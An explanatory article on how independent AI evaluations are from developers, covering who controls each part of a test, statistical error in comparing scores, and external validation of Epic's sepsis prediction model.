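# What makes an AI evaluation independent of the system's developer

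## The parts of an evaluation and who can control each

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system that ends in a reported result or conclusion. The developer is the organisation that built the system, and the evaluator is whoever carries out the test, whether inside or outside the developer. An evaluation is independent to the extent that people other than the developer control it. An evaluation has many parts, and the developer may control some but not others. For example, an outside laboratory may run a test that the developer wrote, and a university may write its own test but still need the developer's permission to access the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on whether the developer controls which systems evaluators examine, what they may ask and how much they disclose.

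With the most capable models, the developer starts out with most of this control. Evaluators need data, logs and access to the model, and the developer has all of these. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

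### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 80% on a test of 500 questions of the kind pharmacists ask about drug interactions. The announcement calls the result independent because an outside testing firm ran the model.

Training data are the material a model learned from. A test set is a collection of questions for measuring the model, and it must stay out of the training data to show how the model handles new questions. A benchmark is a test set with scoring rules that other people can reuse to compare systems. The score is the resulting number, here 80%.

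The company first chose which claim to make. It may also have tested the model on dosage calculations and on prescribing for children, with worse results. This choice matters even if nobody cheats, because marketing staff can look through a dozen internal results and pick a good one.

The test data came from a pharmacy chain that had logged 6,000 helpline questions, from which company staff selected 500. They could have dropped the hard ones on purpose. More likely they dropped the messy ones, with missing details and misspelt drug names, in which case the 80% result applies only to tidy questions. Data provenance is the record of where test data came from, who collected them and who labelled them. The company also kept the 500 questions on its own servers for months. Some may have slipped into the training data, or engineers may have looked at them while adjusting the model. Either would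 be a route to contamination, which means test questions or answers reaching the model before or during the test.

The company's own pharmacists then wrote a reference answer for each logged question, and the testing firm checked a sample. Writers who work with a model every day learn which phrasings it handles well and may use them without noticing. The company also set the scoring rules. Suppose 30 of the 400 passing answers name the right interaction but leave out the dose at which it becomes dangerous. If the rules required the dose, the score would fall from 400 out of 500 (80%) to 370 (74%).

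The company also supplied the model. It could have sent the version it sells, a version with a larger computing budget than any customer will get, or last month's version because it was readily available.

The testing firm ran the model with the run settings that the company recommended. Run settings are the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that the model gets during a test, and they can change a score substantially. For example, if a model gets a question right half the time, three independent attempts with credit for any success raise its probability of passing from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

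The firm's analysts calculated the score alone. They considered removing 20 questions as ambiguous but kept them. If they had removed them and the model had failed all 20, the score would have risen from 80% (400 out of 500) to 83% (400 out of 480).

Under the contract, the company could read the report before release and withhold it. If it had commissioned three such tests and released only the best result, readers could not tell. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of selective reporting in a simulation of the AI market. Each model's published score is the highest it has yet obtained on a benchmark, so the leaderboard keeps lucky measurements and omits unlucky ones.

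The company also paid for the evaluation, and the amount it paid determined how many questions the firm could use and how much time it could spend on them. A firm that hopes for another contract next year also has a reason to accept the recommended settings without argument.

### First, second and third parties

Whether the pharmacy test was a "third-party" evaluation depends on which definitions are used. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the most familiar ones. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract with the company, such as a government department buying the system, does the audit or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, ostensibly independent parties are engaged specifically to do the audit. Under these definitions, the testing firm would be a third party.

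Other writers would classify the same firm differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hired it, and keeps "third-party" for auditors the organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count anyone who has a contract with the audit target as an internal auditor. The meaning of "second-party" also varies, and *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) uses it for both a customer and another team in the developer's own organisation.

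So the same firm, under the same contract, can be called a third party, an external auditor or an internal auditor, depending on the convention. Raji and colleagues' convention is the easiest to apply to evaluations. Under it, the developer carries out a first-party evaluation, a customer or its agent carries out a second-party one, and any other outsider carries out a third-party one. But the label doesn't show who hired the outsider or on what terms, so somebody has to record that separately.

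### The control table

A control table lists each part of an evaluation and whether the developer, an outsider or both controlled it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar reporting format with six features, including who the auditors are, what they evaluated, what access and resources they had, and whether anyone independent reviewed their methods. A control table is narrower because it records only who made each decision.

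| Part | Question to ask | The pharmacy test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who chose what to measure and announce? | Developer |
| Data | Who collected, selected and labelled the material? | Both: the chain collected it, the company selected from it |
| Secrecy of the test | Who could see the questions before the run? | Developer |
| Tasks | Who wrote the questions and reference answers? | Both: the company wrote the answers, the firm checked a sample |
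| Scoring rules | Who decided what counts as a pass? | Developer |
| Model version | Who chose it, and can anyone confirm that customers get the same one? | Developer |
| Run | Who operated the model, and with whose run settings? | Both: the firm operated it, the company recommended settings |
| Analysis | Who decided on exclusions and computed the score? | Outsider |
| Publication | Who can delay, edit or stop the report? | Developer |
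| Payment | Who paid, and who controlled the budget? | Developer |

The developer alone controlled six of the ten parts, and the outsider alone controlled one. The announcement's claim of independence is based mostly on the row for the run, where the developer helped choose the settings. Counting rows isn't enough to judge independence, though, because a single part can ruin a result. How much each part tends to matter is an empirical question. Rows marked "both" need a note on who did what, because the label covers anything from joint authorship to a quick look at a sample.

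### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers of safety-critical software divided independence into kinds long before chatbots. The standard IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation, the work of checking that software meets its requirements and serves its intended use. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, defines independent checking by three parameters:

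- Technical independence calls for "personnel who are not involved in the development of the software". They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools, or else check the tools they share with the developer for errors.
- Managerial independence places the work in a separate organisation, which selects what to test, the techniques and the schedule. It can submit its findings without the development group's prior approval.
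- Financial independence puts control of the budget in an organisation independent of the developer. Where the money originally came from is a further question.

IEEE (2025) has published a newer edition of the standard, and the three kinds remain in official use. They appear in NASA's *SWE-141*, the part of the agency's software handbook on independent checking. In 2013, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorsed the 2004 edition, with exceptions, for safety systems in nuclear plants.

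*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 National Academies report on the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center that was managerially but not financially independent of the Shuttle programme. The office reported to the centre's director, but part of its funding came from the programme.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on each of the three parameters. "Classical" checking, by a wholly separate organisation, is rigorous on all three. "Internal" checking, by the developer's other staff, is conditional on all three, and "embedded" checking, where the developer's staff work alongside the development team, is minimal on all three. The "embedded" evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026, as Kalkar and colleagues describe, are outsiders working inside the company,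 so IEEE's grade does not apply to them. Opinions differ on intermediate cases such as the "modified" form, in which one lead contractor manages both the development and the checking. IEEE regards technical independence as intact in this form because the checkers are separate staff. The National Academies committee was stricter, denying that technical or managerial independence is complete when the checkers take direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers.

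Most rows of the control table fall under one of these kinds. Tasks, scoring rules and analysis are technical matters, the claim and publication are managerial, and payment is financial. The secrecy of the test doesn't clearly fit any of them, because ordinary software in 2004 could not learn the answers to its own test.

### Designing a test and having the means to run it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates design authority from infrastructure authority, because an evaluator may be free to design a test but have no computers to run it on. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and which tasks, measures and scoring to use. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. Within design authority, the paper also distinguishes setting the framework from contributing tasks to someone else's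 framework, which gives an evaluator much less control.

They applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, using public documents. They coded independence as "partial" if the evaluator controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that others can withdraw. They coded it as "high" if the evaluator controls design, execution and publication, and is limited only by resources.

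| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | None | Kenya's part in a multilingual joint test |
| External | External | Not assessed | Georgia Tech medical models; Barcelona fetal ultrasound |
| Shared | External | Minimal | Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents |
| African-led | External | Partial | Uhura; AfroBench; IrokoBench |
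| African-led | Partial | Partial | Lelapa InkubaLM |
| African-led | African-led | High | Sunbird; SAfriSenti |
| African-led | None used | Of the critique or analysis only | Qhala critique of a medical benchmark; Rwandan review |

Evaluators who controlled only the design of an evaluation were never more than partly independent of the developer. The clearest case is Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions in six African languages. The African research community Masakhane designed it, then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through those companies' online services. Either company could have ended that access. OpenAI also provided free credits, and several co-authors worked there.

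Adan and colleagues point out that the finding is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They call it a documented pattern, not a statistical result. A "high" grade does not imply independence from the developer. Sunbird, one of the two projects with that grade, did not depend on outside providers, but it trained the speech-recognition models it evaluated, so its evaluation was first-party. Hardware is also not always what is missing. The Barcelona ultrasound study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet the African hospitals that supplied scans had no documented role in design or analysis.

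The same paper then examines three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that test AI. These were a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025 and an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. The network had ten members, most from rich countries, and the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform. By contrast, the EU AI Office ran tests in the July exercise that others had designed. The reports on the exercises record no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Since Canada is a rich country, national income cannot fully explain who ran the models. The reports may have left out some runs, and Canada or Kenya may have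 chosen its role.

Adan and colleagues add that in the July exercise the automated scorers were least reliable on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of participants with the least control over the scoring tools. Their February figures fit this pattern less well. The scorer disagreed with human reviewers most often on Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan had co-led that exercise and run its own tests.

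### Producing facts and reviewing evidence

Outsiders can also join an evaluation at different stages. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. The non-profit evaluator METR does both. It generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models.

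Shlegeris thinks that the two call for different skills and that writers on AI auditing conflate them too often. Shlegeris also tentatively suggests that during the main period of risk, outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts and companies should report the rest. An outside reviewer could then control the analysis row of the table while the developer controls every row above it. Such a reviewer can catch a conclusion that does not follow from the measurements, but it is much harder to tell from a report that the developer made a measurement badly or never made it. In the pharmacy test, a reviewer who saw only the company's spreadsheet could confirm that 400 out of 500 is 80% and object to the claim built on it without learning that staff had left out the messy questions.

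### The number, the ranking and the decision

Changing who controls a part of an evaluation can change the score, the ranking of the systems, or the decision someone makes based on the results. These changes often don't occur together.

Suppose a rival's model scored 76% on the pharmacy test, and a hospital group will consider any model above 75%. The stricter scoring rule lowers the company's model from 80% to 74%. If the rival's model also loses six points, it falls to 70%. The ranking stays the same, but both models now miss the hospital group's threshold. Suppose instead that an outsider writes new questions and keeps the old scoring rule, and the company's model scores 77% and the rival's 79%. The rival's model now ranks first, but both still qualify, so only a buyer who wanted the single best model would choose differently.

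A decision can also change when the score doesn't. The hospital might learn that all 500 questions came from one chain's helpline and conclude that scoring 80% on them is weak evidence of how the system would perform on its own wards. Dave and colleagues model a related problem in a simulation where benchmarks, on average, give reasoning and coding more weight than users' needs do. A developer that follows the scores then invests in a different mix of abilities from the one its users want. Dave and colleagues assume this mismatch and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, but the mismatch illustrates how an accurate score can mislead a buyer.

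It helps to write down the decision an evaluation will inform before looking at the control table, because the decision determines how much error in the score is tolerable. If the company's model scores 80%, a hospital that requires at least 60% could tolerate an error of 15 points, while one that requires 79% could not tolerate an error of two.

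## Working out which part caused a difference between two results

A reported gap is the developer's published result minus the result of a more independent evaluation of the same system. If a hospital tests the pharmacy company's model and gets 71%, against the company's 80%, the reported gap is 9 points, but the gap alone does not show that the company inflated its score.

But the hospital changed almost everything at once. It took new questions from its own wards, wrote its own prompt, had its own pharmacists mark the answers, and paid for the work with a research grant. Harder questions might have widened the gap by 6 points and stricter marking by 4, while a better prompt might have narrowed it by 1. In that case the company did nothing wrong. Effects can also cancel out. If contamination had added 5 points to the company's score and the hospital's questions were 5 points easier, the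 gap would be zero.

The hospital can learn more by changing one part at a time. It could run the company's 500 questions with the company's run settings, then with its own settings, and finally run its own questions with its own settings. If the scores were 79%, 76% and 71%, the change of operator would account for 1 point of the gap, the settings for 3, and the questions and their marking for 5. These amounts may depend on the order of the changes, since a prompt that helps with tidy questions may do little for messy ones. Some of the differences may also be due to chance.

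### Comparisons that change one part

To find out whether it matters who runs a test, an outsider can repeat it with the same questions, scoring rules and model version, but the score will still vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, without changing the settings between runs. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and settings. The standard deviation, a measure of the spread between runs, was typically about 1.5 points. With that much spread, two single runs will differ by up to about 4 points 95% of the time, so a smaller gap is no reason to suspect either tester.

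The new runner may also be testing a different model without knowing it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network formerly made up of AI Safety Institutes, warns that companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. One host might limit how much text the model can read, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. If an AI model marks the answers, the runner must also use the same judge. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that on one safety benchmark the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

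A second kind of comparison keeps the same runner but changes the tasks. A fresh test consists of new items written to match an old test, so that no existing model can have trained on them. A lower score on the fresh test may indicate contamination. GSM1k, a fresh version of a school mathematics test, is based on this idea. The score may also be lower because the new items are harder, even when their writers try to prevent it.

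ImageNet-v2 is a fresh version of a well-known image recognition test. Its creators tried to match the difficulty of the old pictures using the share of human annotators who agreed that a picture fitted its label, but models still did much worse on the new pictures. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching. Each picture had only a few annotators, so some ambiguous pictures got high agreement by luck, and the creators matched them with pictures that were clear. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every picture to 40 annotators, average agreement was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this mismatch reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6.

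Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by measuring difficulty again with new annotators after choosing the items. They can also give both tests to people, or to a model that predates the old test. If those scores are also lower on the new test, the new items are probably harder.

Testing the same model at a new site raises a similar problem, because the cases differ. Engstrom and colleagues compare this problem to repeating a drug study for an age-related disease, where researchers must match the ages of the two groups before comparing results. Suppose the pharmacy model answers 90% of routine questions and 60% of complicated ones correctly, wherever it is used. If two-thirds of the chain's questions are routine, it scores 80% there. If only one-third of the hospital's are routine, it scores 70%. Reweighting the hospital's results to the chain's mix gives 80%, so the mix explains the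 whole gap. The hospital should still base its purchase on the 70%, because that is the performance its staff would get. Labels can also confound the comparison, since pharmacists at the two sites may disagree about which answers are correct. Having one panel label a sample from both sites would show how much they disagree.

The last comparison keeps the work the same and changes who pays for it. This is the hardest comparison to make without changing anything else, because whoever pays usually also chooses the evaluator and sets the budget. If evaluators paid by developers report better results, the money may have influenced them, or developers may have hired lenient evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random separates these explanations. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned pollution auditors at random, though it changed the auditors' pay and added checks on their work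 at the same time.

### The standard error of a score

Before looking for the cause of a gap, an evaluator should check whether chance alone could have produced it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar questions. Another sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much the score would typically vary. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

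√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If evaluators drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the full supply.

| Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 6.1 points | ± 12 points |
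| 250 | 25% | 2.7 points | ± 5.4 points |
| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 points |
| 1,205 | 80% | 1.2 points | ± 2.3 points |

The rows with 50 and 250 questions roughly match the sizes involved in the FrontierMath holdout, a set of test items withheld from the developer. The last row matches the size of GSM1k. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions because n is under a square root.

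The gap between scores on two separate sets of questions is less certain than either score, because both scores contribute error. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the scores' squared standard errors. For 50 held-back and 250 open questions, with both scores near 25%, this is √(6.1² + 2.7²), or about 6.7 points. The gap must therefore be at least 1.96 × 6.7, or about 13 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

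The test would still miss a true gap of 13 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below 13. For the test to detect a gap 80% of the time, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 19 points. Adding open questions barely helps, because even with an unlimited number of them, the 50 held-back questions would keep the threshold for significance at 12 points. Detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time would take about 1,180 questions in each set.

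### Paired comparison

When both runs use the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Wang (2025) illustrates the advantage with school exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the 10-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence of a difference between the students.

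Suppose the company's run of the pharmacy test scores 80% and the hospital's run of the same 500 questions scores 76%:

| | Hospital's run: right | Hospital's run: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company's run: right | 370 | 30 |
| Company's run: wrong | 10 | 90 |

If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of 5.1 points and is not statistically significant. McNemar's test uses the pairing and considers only the 40 questions on which the runs disagree. If the change of runner had no effect, those 40 should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand. The paired margin of error is about 2.5 points. To detect a gap of this size 80% of the time, a paired comparison would need about 385 questions, while an unpaired one would need about 1,680 in each run.

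Pairing usually reduces the required number of questions by less when two different models are compared, because they agree less often. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated a median reduction by a factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard.

Repeating each question also helps, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. Wang gives figures for models scoring around 50% on a programming test of 164 questions. The gap between two models must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one that averages repeated answers.

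Pairing requires the result for every question, so an outside runner should ask the developer for those as well as the total. Results on a fresh test or a holdout can't be paired with results on the old test, because the questions are different. Detecting a gap that might reveal contamination therefore takes far more questions than detecting a gap between runners.

The two comparisons also need different measures of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider supply of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator checking only whether a new runner changed the score on these 500 questions can use benchmark accuracy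 and count only the variation between runs. An evaluator comparing an old test with a fresh one needs generalized accuracy.

### When the simple formula gives too narrow an interval

The formula works poorly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, however few questions the test has. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, a standard alternative in statistical software, or a Bayesian interval. For a score of 25% on 50 questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 15% to 38%, compared with 13% to 37% from the simple formula.

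The formula also assumes that the questions are independent of each other. An evaluator learns much less from ten versions of one question with the numbers changed than from ten unrelated questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from templates that each produce versions of one problem with different numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates.

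A textbook correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how similar the results within a source are. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten questions per template, the multiplier is about 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones. A small holdout should therefore draw on many sources, even if that means fewer questions from each.

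Adding more questions cannot fix errors that come from the choice of judge or prompt. In two applications, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out these choices. More questions narrow the ordinary interval around a score, but the score may still depend heavily on one judge. Using several judges reduces this problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also advises evaluators to have people mark some of the answers and use those marks to correct the judge's bias. This correction is needed even when the judge and people agree closely.

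### Why "no gap found" is weak evidence

Suppose a model scores 25% on both the 250 open questions and the 50 held-back ones. The measured gap is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −13 to +13 points. If access to the open questions had raised the developer's score by 10 points, a comparison of this size would miss the effect about two times out of three. Kotawala makes the same point about leaderboards. Among the top ten models on one test of 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small to detect reliably, but those models may still differ.

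An evaluator who claims there is no important gap has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole interval lies inside that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, called equivalence testing. It also compares two samples from the same model to see what differences appear when there is no real one.

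With a limit of 5 points, the 250 open questions cannot support the claim, however large the holdout is, because their margin of error alone is 5.4 points. Two tests of 1,205 questions each, with scores of 80% on both, would give a margin of 3.2 points for the difference, which could be small enough to support the claim.

### Current guidance

Few evaluators report any of this. Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers included any statistics. In January 2026 the US government published draft guidance for public comment, which NIST describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing results beyond what the test covered. In July 2026 NAAIMES also advised third-party evaluators to calculate how many questions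 they need, run each question several times, and adjust prompts using different questions from those used for the final score.

NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, so it gives little help with finding the cause of a difference between two results. It does tell evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and to investigate substantial discrepancies, in case their copy of the model is faulty. The set it suggests for this check may contain only two to five questions. With five questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 18 points, so the check would catch only a badly broken setup.

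Checking for mistakes could also bias the outcome if evaluators do it only when their result differs from the developer's. They will then tend to correct errors that widen the gap and miss errors that hide it. Evaluators can prevent this by listing their checks in advance and running them whether or not the scores agree.

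## Where the test data came from: evidence from clinical prediction models

A clinical prediction model calculates a risk score from facts about a patient, such as age, pulse and blood results. Researchers have tested hundreds of these models first on the developer's patients and then on patients from other sources, so medicine has many reported differences in performance between the two groups.

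External validation means testing a prediction model on people or places that played no part in building it. Holding back some of the developer's own records is a weaker check. A developer with 10,000 records could build a model on 8,000 of them, chosen at random, and test it on the other 2,000. This would show whether the model worked only on the patients used to build it, but not whether it would work at other hospitals, because the same staff at the same hospitals treated all 10,000 patients and coded their records. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 guide for medical researchers, warns that some authors split one dataset and wrongly call the result external validation.

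### AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three patients without it score 5, 2 and 1. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each patient who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers call the AUROC the AUC or the c statistic.

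A hospital also has to choose a threshold above which the software alerts staff. Three more numbers describe how the model performs at that threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the patients tested:

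positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients who get a correct alert, and the denominator adds the share who get a false one. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 89% of alerts are correct if half the patients have the disease, but only 14% are correct if 2% have it.

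### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects it before doctors do. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

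Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. They used the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital had played no part in building the model. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had claimed.

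At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model caught only 183 that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors already knew.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model, and that the threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag many patients. The threshold affects the alert figures but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A lack of tuning could explain some of the AUROC gap.

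Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use in different ways. Epic also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or health systems.

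Another explanation is what researchers call label leakage. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score rose when a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered them. If the patient later met the formal criteria for sepsis, that high score counted as a successful prediction, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis first.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and calculated the AUROC three times, changing only which of the model's scores counted:

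| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Part of that drop occurs because the model has less information early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same change, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Having less data early in a stay may therefore account for about 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and reliance on clinicians' decisions may account for much of the rest.

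The same model at the same hospital scored above Epic's best figure under one counting rule and below the 2021 result under another. A difference in rules could therefore account for the whole 2021 gap, even if Michigan's patients did not differ from those of Epic's three health systems. But University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test of version 1 on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, where the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis.

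### Version 2 and the 2026 study

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, a redesign, in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold separately at each system so that sensitivity was 60% at all four.

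| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis prevalence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

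Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at its three internal test sites. One of the four outside systems scored just below that range, one within it and two above it, so the outside results were not lower overall. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study. They found a large gap for one version and none for the next, so hostility to Epic is a poor explanation for their earlier result.

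Most alerts were still false. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, and at 60% sensitivity the model flagged about 25 of them. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or about 163. Only 25 of the 188 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 13%. The model's AUROC of 0.82 is also accurate, but a nurse who answers the alerts will mostly notice that few of them are correct.

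A higher AUROC also didn't mean more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon or Emory because so few of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds also varied widely. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60% sensitivity, while Emory's threshold was 37. If a hospital with patients and scores like Michigan's had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer cases than it expected.

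### What the developer still controlled

The hospitals supplied the patients for the 2026 study, and the researchers chose the definition of sepsis and did the analysis. But before switching the model on, each health system had fine-tuned it on historical records of its own inpatients. The test patients came later and weren't in the tuning data, but that data reflected the same hospitals' laboratories, record-keeping and typical patients. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the model performs without tuning. Their results are more useful to a hospital that plans to tune the model than to one that plans to install it as delivered.

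In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. By the usual method, its AUROC was 0.86, which matches the top of Epic's range. Local tuning is therefore probably not the only reason version 2 performed well, although the study covered a single regional network.

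Epic also influenced which patients the study included. It had found that the model's scores were erratic during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, and it recommended ignoring those scores. The researchers followed this advice and therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

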